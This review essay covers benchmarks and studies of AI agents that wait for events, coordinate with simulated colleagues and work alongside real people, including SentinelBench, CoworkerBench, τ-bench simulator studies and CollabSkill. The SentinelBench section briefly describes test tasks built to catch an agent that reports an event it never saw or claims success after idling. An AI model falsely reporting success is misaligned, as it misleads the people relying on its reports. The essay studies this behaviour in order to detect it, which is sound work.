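Colleagues also can't hold a conversation on their own. One can send another a message, but the recipient doesn't act on it until the agent or the script gives them a turn. In a real packing machine purchase, the finance officer might settle a budget question with the warehouse without involving the agent. In CoworkerBench, this can happen only if the researchers wrote it into the script. An agent that sensibly leaves two colleagues to sort something out could wait for an answer that never comes, and one that relays every message between them might score higher than it should.

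The agent never has to decide when to check its inbox, because it can ask to wait until something arrives. Barres and colleagues point out that a tester could remove this option and make the agent estimate when to look.

Each test covers a single day in a small organisation, so although a colleague can be out of the office, none can promise an answer on Monday, forget, and need a tactful reminder on Thursday. The simulated colleagues may also be more patient and cooperative than real ones.

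### The skill of waiting

An agent without a tool to wake it can spend a lot of money checking for an event that hasn't happened yet. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including email, a calendar and a stock-trading service. The agent must watch for an event and respond to it, for instance by reporting when a share price reaches $500 or applying for a job when a suitable advertisement appears. Events take place in real time, and each task normally lasts ten minutes.

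In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. These tasks catch an agent that reports the event without seeing it. Without them, an agent could pass many of the other tasks by waiting nine and a half minutes and then reporting success. These 20 tasks aren't enough on their own, because an agent that never reports anything would pass them all.

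Maldaner and colleagues gave agents one of two waiting tools. The first pauses the agent for a number of seconds the agent chooses. The second lets the agent describe what it is waiting for, such as a new email, and set a maximum wait. Software then compares the web page with its earlier version about once a second. When something new appears, a language model judges whether it is what the agent was waiting for. The agent resumes only when the model finds a match or the time runs out.

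The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested.

| GPT-5.4 | Pause for a set time | Wait for a described event |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute tasks passed | 68% | 75% |
| – event never happens | 70% | 95% |
| – agent only has to watch | 76% | 92% |
| – agent also has to do something | 60% | 50% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Forty-minute tasks passed | 56% | 69% |
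| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

Agents with the simple pause checked too frequently, often pausing for only five or ten seconds at a time or not at all. GPT-5.4 also stopped early, sometimes while reporting that it hadn't found what it was looking for. When the researchers lengthened the tasks to 40 minutes, most of its failures with the simple pause came from stopping too soon. One of these longer tasks cost $31.15 to run.

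GPT-5.4 did worse with the second tool, however, on tasks that required some action, such as opening each chat to look for an attachment, possibly because the software can detect a change only on the page it is watching. For the two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, the success rate was almost the same with either tool, but the second tool cut the median cost by about half.

These models are no longer the leading ones, and newer models may be more patient. The effect of the tools on cost is likely to last longer. An agent that checks every ten seconds for an email reply that takes 19 hours will check nearly 7,000 times. That is expensive with any model, but a notification when the reply arrives would make the checks unnecessary. Because the tools matter this much, a score for waiting partly measures the software around the model, and two companies could get quite different results from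 the same model.

SentinelBench tests only patience, because nothing the agent does will make the share price rise sooner. Patience can be the wrong response when the agent is waiting for a person. A finance officer who has forgotten a request may not answer until the agent sends a reminder, and an agent that learned to wait only from tasks like SentinelBench's might never send one.

### A proposed test of longer waits

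*The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes software for agents whose work outlasts a single session. An agent writes a note on a shared board about what it is waiting for and what it should do next, then stops running. Another agent manages the board, matches new events to the notes, and restarts the agents that were waiting for them.

Hunt and colleagues also propose WaitBench, a benchmark that would keep the model the same and vary the software around it. It would have a simulated clock, a simulated person and nine groups of scenarios covering waiting, waking up, handing over work and dealing with failures. It would suit a test in which a manager approves requests after random delays, which would show whether an agent can cope with a schedule it hasn't seen before. WaitBench is still a design, and they haven't run it.

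In three small simulated pilots, the cost of waiting with a board that wakes agents when an event occurs stayed the same however long the wait lasted, while the cost of simple repeated checking rose about 165-fold. An ordinary program that watched for the event cost even less than the board. The board never woke an agent for the wrong event, but it missed 3.6% of the events that should have woken one. If such misses are independent, an agent that waits for 20 replies has about a 52% chance of missing at least one. In a purchase, for example, finance might approve the payment while the agent keeps waiting for approval. An agent that relies on notifications should therefore also set itself a time to check.

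### Comparing the clocks

The choice of clock determines which mistakes a test can detect.

| Clock | What makes time pass | What a test can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PeopleJoin, TheAgentCompany) | Nothing | Whom the agent asks, and how well | Late questions, missing reminders, missed deadlines |
| Real time (SentinelBench) | Actual seconds | Excessive checking, giving up, reaction time | Delays of days, unless the test also takes days |
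| Simulated time (CoworkerBench) | The agent's turns and chosen waits | Work done in the wrong order, waits that last too long | The speed of the model |
| Automatic jump to the next event | The next message or scheduled event | Whether the agent resumes correctly after a long gap | How the agent behaves during silence |

Running tests in real time is the most direct way to measure waiting, but it is slow. Running SentinelBench's 100 tasks one after another at 40 minutes each could take 67 hours for one model with one tool. Real time also makes the score depend on the computer running the model. Qwen had the slowest reactions in SentinelBench partly because the researchers ran it on their own, slower equipment. Barres and colleagues cite a stronger case from Gaia2, another benchmark in which time passes while the model thinks. When its designers removed the delay caused by thinking, one model's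 success rate on urgent tasks rose from zero to 34.4%. Including this delay helps a company choose a model to answer urgent calls, but it makes it harder to tell whether an agent judged the situation badly or was too slow.

Simulated time removes this problem and makes long days practical to test. The agent's part of an eight-hour CoworkerBench day takes a median of 15 minutes of real time. People can't use the same clock, though, because their time doesn't stop between actions. When professionals took the agent's place, the researchers ran the clock at eight times normal speed, so the people were under more time pressure than the agents.

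Having the clock jump automatically to the next event takes the least computation when a test covers weeks, but it can remove the important decision of whether and when to send a reminder. Suppose the agent asks finance for approval on Monday and the officer replies on Thursday. If the clock goes straight to Thursday, an agent that would have sent a reminder every hour looks the same as one that would have sent only one, on Wednesday. If the officer replies only after a reminder, the clock jumps to the end of the test, and the agent never gets a chance to send one.

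A tester can avoid this by letting the agent set alarms and running the clock until an alarm, a message or a deadline, whichever comes first. An agent that sets one alarm for Wednesday needs only a few extra turns to get through the week. CoworkerBench already offers both kinds of wait within a single day. The same method could cover two weeks with a finance officer who approves payments only on Tuesdays and Fridays, in slightly more turns than a day with a colleague who answers in 12 minutes.

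## How closely simulated people match real ones

Almost every score in the last two sections comes from tests in which language models play the people. The simulation gap is the difference between results with simulated people and results with real ones. Two studies from early 2026 measured it on τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier. They kept the tasks and the agent the same but had real people play the customers.

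### People in the customer's role

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom attempted four of 18 shop tasks. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks that GPT-4o completed in none of the runs, three that it completed in one, and so on up to five.

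In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three people attempt each of the 165 shop and airline tasks and compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 340, in four countries | 451, in the United States |
| Tasks | 18 | 165 |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
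| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated customers | 50.0% | Up to 77.8%, and above 63.6% for most general-purpose models |

The five-point gap in the first study is an average in which larger errors partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues measure such errors by calibration error, the average size of the gap across difficulty levels. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones with a simulator, but on 30% and 70% with people. Both averages are 50%, yet the calibration error is 10 points. In the study, the calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points.

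Part of that error would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably got that label through bad luck. Luck is a worse explanation for the shortfall on the middling tasks. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all 115 shop tasks, so if a task scored 60%, its score was probably not inflated by chance, though there were only three such tasks.

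It is also unclear how much of the lower success with people was the agent's fault. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 49% of the failures and the customer alone caused 40%. With people, the agent caused about 24% and the customer 62%, often by misunderstanding the instructions or following only part of them. Real customers don't have to remember a script, so role-play probably adds some failures that they wouldn't cause. But real customers do misread their options, and a good agent would catch some of their mistakes.

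Participants in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues also thought the agent had succeeded, at least in part, in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program had marked as failures. The program scored people's and simulators' conversations by the same rule, so comparing their success rates is more informative than looking at either rate alone.

### What people did differently

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and wrote "I am not sure" when asked about the order. The person needed eight messages to finish the conversation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full, polite sentences and needed three.

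Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured such differences by counting how often each kind of message occurred. If a behaviour appears in a share *M* of the simulator's messages and *H* of people's, its similarity score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

A score of 100 means the rates are equal. Polite words appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, so the score is 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or 48 out of 100.

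| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expressions of doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a simulator that doubles a rare behaviour from 1% to 2% loses as much as one that doubles a common behaviour from 40% to 80%. The second error would matter far more to an agent.

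People were also blunter when something went wrong. After an agent opened the wrong flight reservation, a participant replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. The simulated customer apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add bags to another. The figures for changes of approach cover all messages, not just those that followed a mistake, so they are weaker evidence about reactions to errors than the example suggests.

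The researchers gave each simulator an overall score by averaging four groups of behaviour scores with two other scores, for agreement on success rates and on the ratings customers gave afterwards. Different groups of human participants scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2. Outside OpenAI's models, more capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. None of the 31 simulators is a current leading model, so the size of today's gap is uncertain.

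Simulators also differ in how they handle disagreement. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real and simulated user replies at points in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had just challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users disputed 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One simulator based on a GPT model disputed challenges and endorsements equally often, at 27.1%. Its replies depended mainly on whether the assistant was right, which made little difference to real users. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to real users, so only some simulators have this fault.

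### Differences between groups of speakers

The agent's success rate varied a lot between groups. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, it succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% for Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and not statistically significant.

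The agent chose the right action but got its details wrong in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the comparison group. A test with one standard simulated customer wouldn't reveal this difference. The calibration error was also larger for these speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7.

When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of Indian, Kenyan and African American Vernacular English speakers, but further from those of Nigerian and Standard American English speakers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried a broader set of instructions on 50 tasks, asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as people did, and its overall score for likeness to people fell from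 70.9 to 64.6.

### Keeping to the instructions

A simulator can play the part that the test's designer wrote without resembling real people. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested whether seven simulators played their parts on 375 customer-service tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 used the simulator's private instructions to write an average of 5.7 criteria per task, then graded each conversation. A simulator passes only if it meets every criterion.

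The simulated customer's most common failure was volunteering details too early. It is instructed to wait until the agent asks for them. In one telephone task, the customer opened with a full name and phone number. The agent still had to repair the phone, but it passed without having to ask who was calling.

The agent's score doesn't show when a simulated person has volunteered information the agent should have had to ask for, because the score depends mainly on the final result. Suppose a test is meant to show whether an agent will ask the manager for the latest delivery date. If the simulated manager volunteers "by 1 March" in the first message, an agent that would never have asked places the same correct order as one that would have, so both pass and the test doesn't show which one would have asked.

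Across the seven simulators, 24.4% of the agent's successes came in conversations where the simulator had broken its instructions. The agent's pass rate was 52 percentage points lower when the simulated customer abandoned or changed the goal. Early disclosure of information lowered the pass rate by only 4 points on average, and raised it in some groups of tasks. In successful conversations, early disclosure also saved the agent about one tool call on average, so the agent did less of the work the task was supposed to require.

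Real customers volunteer their names too, so a simulator that follows its instructions strictly isn't necessarily realistic. A designer might still want a customer who waits to be asked, because that makes the agent's questions measurable. The grading also misses some failures. A separate check of the telephone tasks found 54 conversations in which the simulator failed to take an action it should have taken, and in 23 of them it had met every grading criterion.

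GPT-5.5's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller range, from 67.0% to 75.9%, among four simulators on all the shop tasks. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports much less variation, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across simulators. Its researchers also read 312 simulated replies and judged only four wrong, but they didn't run the same tasks with people. Agreement between simulators also doesn't rule out a fault that they all share.

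### Resembling people and ranking agents

A company choosing between two agents may not care whether a simulated customer says "please" too often, as long as the better agent wins. Ranking agents correctly is a separate requirement from resembling people. These invented results show how a simulator can meet one and fail the other:

| Agent | Success with people | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
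| A | 60% | 85% | 54% |
| B | 50% | 75% | 56% |
| C | 40% | 65% | 42% |

Unlike the real customers, Simulator 1 writes long, polite messages and gives all its information without being asked. It overstates every agent's success rate by 25 points but ranks the agents correctly. Simulator 2 writes much more like the real customers, and its success rates are within 6 points of theirs, but it ranks B above A because its simulated customers are too easily satisfied by B's confident tone. Simulator 1 is more useful for choosing an agent, though it would be a poor guide to how many customers will still need help from staff.

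Simulator 1 would also stop ranking the agents correctly if they differed mainly in how well they asked questions, because a customer who volunteers everything removes the advantage of asking good ones. A tester who adds a different kind of agent or task therefore needs to check the ranking again.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, measured both requirements on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, games, designs and other products. A simulator then played each user with a new agent. The researchers scored how well the simulator ranked nine agents, how closely it resembled users as a group, and how closely it resembled the particular user it was playing, including that person's goal and requirements. Their own simulators received a profile drawn from the original session.

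| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Likeness to the group | Likeness to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulator from SimulatorArena, an earlier project, ranked the nine agents most accurately. Its ranking agreed with the reference ranking on about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. The Sonnet 5 simulator resembled real users more closely but agreed on about 26. The reference ranking was based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. A language model classified those reactions as acceptance, correction and so on, so users didn't rank the agents directly.

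A plausible simulated user can still spoil a comparison between agents. In one example, a user asked for a complete video channel package, including a logo and banner. One agent delivered the image files, while another supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested whether measures of simulator quality detect such problems. They deliberately introduced ten faults, such as approving broken work, switching to another goal or favouring one agent. Four earlier sets of measures detected at most six, and the behaviour measures from the study of 31 simulators detected none. The new set detected all ten, but they designed both the faults and the measures. One fault, ending conversations too soon, made simulated users look more human by some measures, because the unmodified simulator talked for longer than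 people did and the fault brought its conversations closer to the length of real ones.

There is some direct evidence that simulators can predict comparisons between AI systems. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI interviewers with 450 people on three topics, then repeated the studies with simulated participants. The real and simulated results had an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures of interview quality. Scores can correlate highly without matching, so this is better evidence for comparing interviewers than for predicting how well one interviewer will do. Interviews also differ from purchases because the participant has nothing to approve or deliver.

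Another way to check a simulator is to have it compare two agents when the better one is already known. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays coding sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user objected to and the other told to avoid them. A useful simulator should prefer the second agent, even if its replies don't match the real user's wording.

### Models trained to play users

General-purpose models are trained to be helpful assistants, which may explain why they are so helpful when they play customers. A natural remedy is to train a model on what users write. Jain and Sandhu cite work by Naous and colleagues and by Shirley Wu and colleagues in which models built to simulate users resembled people more closely than assistants told to play users did.

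That advantage hasn't carried over to agent tests so far. Zhou, Sun and colleagues included four models trained to simulate users or sound human, and their overall likeness scores ranged from 46.9 to 67.2, compared with 76.0 for the best general-purpose model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5, but HumanLike-7B, a version of it trained to sound more human, scored only 59.8. Agents succeeded less often with all four trained models than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role instructions rather than to realistic behaviour. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

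MIMESIS-9B, a newer trained simulator, did better at resembling users as a group, tying for second in Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' comparison, but it came last at resembling individuals and at ranking agents. These trained models are all small, so the results don't show that training is the wrong approach. A larger model trained on conversations between people and agents might learn to write like a customer without losing track of what that customer wants.

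### Why testers still use simulators

The main reason to simulate people is still the cost of their time. Seshadri and colleagues expected four conversations to take a participant 35 to 40 minutes. At that pace, one run of UserProxyBench's 375 tasks would take people about 55 to 63 hours. Gemma-31B, one of the simulators that follow instructions more closely, could simulate all the customers for less than $7. The difference matters even more in training, where an agent may repeat each task dozens of times.

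Simulators also let a tester change one condition at a time. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues could introduce their ten faults only because they controlled the simulated user's instructions.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents' ranking stays the same, there is some reason to trust the simulator for that use. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, propose that studies without such a check at least report how much their conclusions change with a different simulated person. This would reveal a result that depends on one unusually patient simulated customer, but it could miss a bias shared by all the simulators, such as being more patient than real people.

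### Delays, silence and forgetting

None of these studies compared simulated people's reply times with those of real people. In the two τ-bench studies, participants sat at a chat window until they finished. Huang included only users who replied, so the study doesn't show how many stopped replying after the assistant disagreed with them.

The most relevant comparison is in *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 people played a cooking game while AI assistants watched and gave advice. Simulated players wrote messages of about the same length as people's, with a similarity of 0.89 out of 1. But the similarity was only 0.05 for both how often they spoke and how often they responded, because people did both far less. The researchers suspect that their software too often prompted the simulated players to consider speaking.

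If office simulators have the same fault, tests that use them will overstate how much an agent gains by asking questions. An agent that sends a simulated manager five messages may get five answers, while a real manager might answer one and the agent would have to decide what to do about the rest. The cooking result can't show how large this effect would be in an office, because a person playing a game has different reasons for not replying than a manager with a full inbox.

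Other simulators include timing that hasn't been checked against real people's. InterviewPlayground estimates how long each answer would take from its number of syllables plus a pause, and uses the total to decide when an interview ends. Its comparison with real participants covered the quality of the interviews, not the length of the pauses. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026), a study of simulated callers, controls pauses within a phone conversation but doesn't compare them with human speech. Even if those pauses matched human ones, that wouldn't show whether a simulator can reproduce longer delays, such as an approval that takes a week.

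Simulated forgetting is also poorly tested. Zheng and colleagues schedule moments at which a simulated cook forgets or skips a step. Their human participants made the same types of mistake, but this doesn't show that the simulated cooks forget as often or at the same points. InterviewPlayground instead adds random errors when it selects which memories a simulated participant can recall. Three experts could recognise other traits in the transcripts, such as talkativeness, but struggled to judge memory because a transcript doesn't show what someone failed to remember.

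The comparisons with people also involve one user at a time. CoworkerBench checked whether its simulated colleagues followed their rules, not whether real colleagues would have behaved that way. No study seems to have put people in the colleagues' roles and measured whether they refer the agent to someone else, forget a promise or need a second reminder.

Delays may be the easiest part of a simulated person to make realistic, because they don't require a language model. A tester could draw reply times at random from an organisation's email records, including the few replies that take days and the messages that never get a reply. It is harder to simulate how people behave after a delay. Someone who answers after a week may have forgotten the question, and a reminder may help or irritate depending on how the agent writes it. Measuring these effects would require having people work with an agent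 for several weeks and recording every message they leave unanswered.

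## Experiments with real participants

When real people work with an agent, researchers don't have to write the participants' preferences or script their mistakes. But participants' time is expensive, so most of these experiments are small and short.

### Working without taking turns

In the customer-service tests, the agent and the customer take turns to speak, unlike colleagues who share a document. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used testbed in which a person and an agent can act at any time. The two share a workspace, such as a text editor, and either can send several messages without waiting for a reply. Software alerts the agent when the workspace changes, a message arrives, or nothing has happened for a set time.

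The testbed has three tasks: planning a trip, analysing tables of data, and writing the related-work section of a research paper. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o played a person with hidden preferences. In the real condition, 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need completed 150 sessions, 50 per task, with an agent that also ran on GPT-4o.

Shao and colleagues measured whether each session produced a result, how good it was, and how satisfied the person was. They also measured how evenly the two sides shared the initiative. If *p* is the agent's share of the messages that steer the work, the measure is

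$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It equals 1 when each side sends half of these messages, 0.81 when one side sends three-quarters, and 0 when one side sends them all.

| Real participants | Trip planning | Reviewing research | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the joint result to the agent's solo result | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| 95% confidence interval | 76–96% | 53–79% | 62–86% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
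| Shared initiative (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o is far behind current models. The comparison also favours collaboration, because the solo agent saw only the opening request and participants chose between a result they had helped to make and one they hadn't.

In experiments by Shao and colleagues, an agent delivered a travel plan in 73.5% of sessions with a simulated partner, but every session between the same agent and a real person produced a result. They attribute this to participants' efforts to make sure the task got done. Yet 65% of the real sessions contained a communication failure, such as the agent continuing to work without telling anyone what it was doing. A success rate with real people therefore partly measures how hard they work to make up for the agent's failures.

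In a smaller comparison, 70% of the 20 participants in each of two tasks preferred working freely to taking turns. However, everyone used the turn-taking version first, so practice with the agent may explain some of the preference.

### What extra human effort achieves

In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed collaborative effort scaling, a way to check whether the result keeps improving as a person keeps correcting an agent. They plot the quality of the current result against the person's effort, measured in rounds of interaction. If the curve goes flat, more effort is no longer improving the result.

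The method was tested on Collaborative Gym's trip-planning task with simulated users, so the results don't show how real people behave. Plan quality is scored from 0 to 1 by how well the plan meets common-sense requirements and the user's constraints. Some agents had an extra planning step in which they first decided whether to act, send a message or wait. The last column shows the quality reached if the user gives up after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress.

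| Agent | Working alone | First draft | Best draft | If the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extra planning | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.681 | 0.433 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.450 | 0.310 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extra planning | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.687 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.507 | 0.380 |
| GPT-4o, extra planning | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.298 |

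In the first row, Claude Sonnet 4's draft starts at 0.643 and peaks at 0.680, so the user's later effort raised it by only 0.037. All the agents' curves levelled off after about five rounds. GPT-4o without the planning step never did as well with a user as it did alone, and Shen and colleagues found that it tended to get stuck repeating the same actions.

The user's patience also affects which agent looks better. With a patient user, Claude Sonnet 4 reaches the same quality with or without the planning step. With a user who gives up, it does much better without the step (0.534 against 0.433), because it produces something useful sooner. An experiment with only patient participants would miss this difference.

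Expert feedback on finished work can help, but it leaves most failures unfixed. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 322 fairly simple jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, the freelance marketplace where the researchers work. Freelance experts graded each result against a list of criteria and explained what was wrong, and the agent tried again. Between 18% and 23% of the retried jobs then passed. Claude Sonnet 4's overall success rate rose from 39.8% to 51.2%, and GPT-5's from 19.6% to 33.5%.

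UpBench did not test agents that retried without feedback, so some of the improvement after feedback may be due to chance. It also provides little evidence about dependence on people, because agents received the feedback without having to ask for it. But about four in five retried jobs still failed, so an agent that misunderstands a job can't rely on a later review to fix the mistake.

### Separating the agent's contribution from the person's

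An agent that happens to get better partners will score higher. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, dealt with this by borrowing a method from multiplayer video games, which have to rate individual players from the results of teams. They model the score *y* of each session as

$$y = s_A + s_H + \epsilon$$

where *s_A* is the agent's skill, *s_H* is the person's skill at working with agents, and *ε* is random variation.

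Suppose Priya scores 85 with agent A and 80 with agent B, while Tom uses only agent B and scores 60. The simple averages are 85 for A and 70 for B, a gap of 15 points. But Priya, the only person who used both agents, scored only 5 points higher with A. The model therefore attributes most of the other 10 points to Tom and estimates a much smaller difference between the agents.

The calculation starts with the same estimate for every agent and the same estimate for every person. After each session, it compares the actual score with the predicted one and adjusts both estimates, changing the less certain one more. The final ranking subtracts three times the remaining uncertainty from each agent's estimated skill, so an agent can't rank first because of a few lucky sessions.

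The researchers recruited 93 American workers through Upwork and gave them tasks that matched their occupations, drawn from GDPval and two similar collections. The workers completed 386 sessions with five randomly assigned agents, which they installed on their own computers. They earned $20 per task, and the three highest-rated workers received bonuses. Two AI graders scored the finished work from 0 to 100.

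The researchers tested the ranking by drawing random samples from their sessions 10,000 times and recalculating the ranking each time. They also ran three of the agents without a worker, using instructions written by AI researchers.

| Agent | Score with workers | Came first in resampling | Score working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 76.7 | 71.3% | – |
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 23.3% | 77.2 |
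| Codex | 71.3 | 3.6% | 78.0 |
| Manus | 71.2 | 1.4% | – |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 0.4% | 79.4 |

The three agents tested both alone and with people ranked in the opposite order when they worked with people. If this result holds, a buyer can't choose an agent for joint work from its solo scores. But the solo scores are so close that their order could be chance. The grading is another concern, because Gemini CLI wrote the marking criteria, and Gemini CLI and Claude Code applied them. All five agents also used models from early 2026 or before, which newer models have since replaced.

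Claude Cowork and Claude Code use the same model, but Cowork has a graphical interface for people who don't program. Under the rating model, the probability that Cowork is better is over 99.9%. That is far too high, given that Cowork came first in only 71.3% of the resamples. The model's estimate of the uncertainty in each agent's skill is about 0.16 points after roughly 77 sessions per agent. This would be plausible only if scores varied by little more than a point between sessions, and scores for open-ended work almost certainly vary more.

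Adding the two skills together also assumes that an agent helps everyone equally. An agent that explains every step might help a beginner but slow down an expert, and a single rating would hide this.

Differences between workers seem to matter more than differences between these agents. The quarter of workers with the highest estimated skill produced better results than the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, against 27% for the lowest quarter. The method exaggerates this gap because skill was estimated from the same sessions. The number of messages a worker sent was almost unrelated to the score (correlation 0.05), so message counts are a poor measure of how well people and agents work together.

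### What professionals did with an agent's work

*KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded the whole work process, whereas CollabSkill graded only the finished work. Fifty professionals from 40 occupations, including architects, lawyers and sound designers, brought problems from their own jobs. Each person planned a series of connected steps and then worked through them in two sessions, which lasted 69 minutes on average. They worked mainly with Claude but could use any other software.

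The researchers mapped who did what and when, and traced what happened to 692 pieces of the agents' work. People used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Participants in legal work modified 41%, about twice the share in any other field.

Much of this happened where the agent couldn't see it. One architect asked Claude for a room layout and received it about 26 minutes later. The architect then rebuilt the walls in a separate design program, keeping the room arrangement but correcting how people would move through the lobby. Claude could not have learned from the chat which parts of its layout had survived.

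An agent that could predict such corrections could decide when to ask a question first, but current models can't predict them reliably. When forecasting whether a person would use, modify or reject a piece of work, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, compared with 0.27 for always guessing "use". Both did better when identifying the response after seeing it, scoring 0.71 and 0.68, although GPT-6 Astra attempted only about half of the cases in each test.

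People who said they had a clearer plan worked alone for longer before turning to the agent, with a correlation of 0.53. How often they delegated is less informative, because the researchers encouraged participants to use the agent at least five times in the first session and at every step in the second.

Changes of plan appear in the results mainly as work that people modified or rejected. One video producer asked an AI tool for a clip of a schoolyard, then gave up on it because the sound was unusable and there were no credits left to try again. The data show that people often changed course after seeing what an agent produced, but not how often they changed the goal itself.

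Sessions in which people did more work while the agent was busy received slightly lower collaboration ratings (correlation −0.24). Hayati and colleagues suggest that working in parallel makes coordination harder. The cause could also run the other way, since people may start something else because the agent is slow. In one case, a sound designer asked Claude to analyse a promotional video. Claude ran out of time after almost 20 minutes, then needed another ten for a short extract. By then the designer had finished most of the other work.

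### When people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a GPT-4o agent in their web browsers. Each person completed ten standard tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice. The agent couldn't ask for help, so participants had to watch it. The browser highlighted each action the agent proposed, and they could let the agent go ahead, pause it or take over.

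| Average per task | Standard tasks | Participants' own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps by the agent | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Steps by the person | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Agent's time | 93.1 seconds | 71.7 seconds |
| Person's time | 23.9 seconds | 13.8 seconds |

The person's time in this table covers only their own actions. Participants also had to watch the agent to know when to step in, so a standard task occupied them for closer to the full 117 seconds than the 23.9 seconds they spent acting. When asked whether the agent had made them faster, they gave an average answer of 4.05 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral.

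People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get past obstacles such as drop-down menus, and to express preferences they hadn't mentioned. Some realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. If the agent had asked a good question at that moment, the person could have answered it in seconds and done something else until then.

Participants also differed in how they shared control. Some hardly ever stepped in, some stepped in often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and others took over late and finished the task themselves. The study had only 20 participants, so these four styles are a useful description but not an established classification.

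Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would step in, so that the agent could ask at those moments. People had stepped in on 37 of the 251 test steps. The best model flagged 16 steps and was right about 8 of them, so it missed 29 of the 37. Its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as always predicting that no one would step in.

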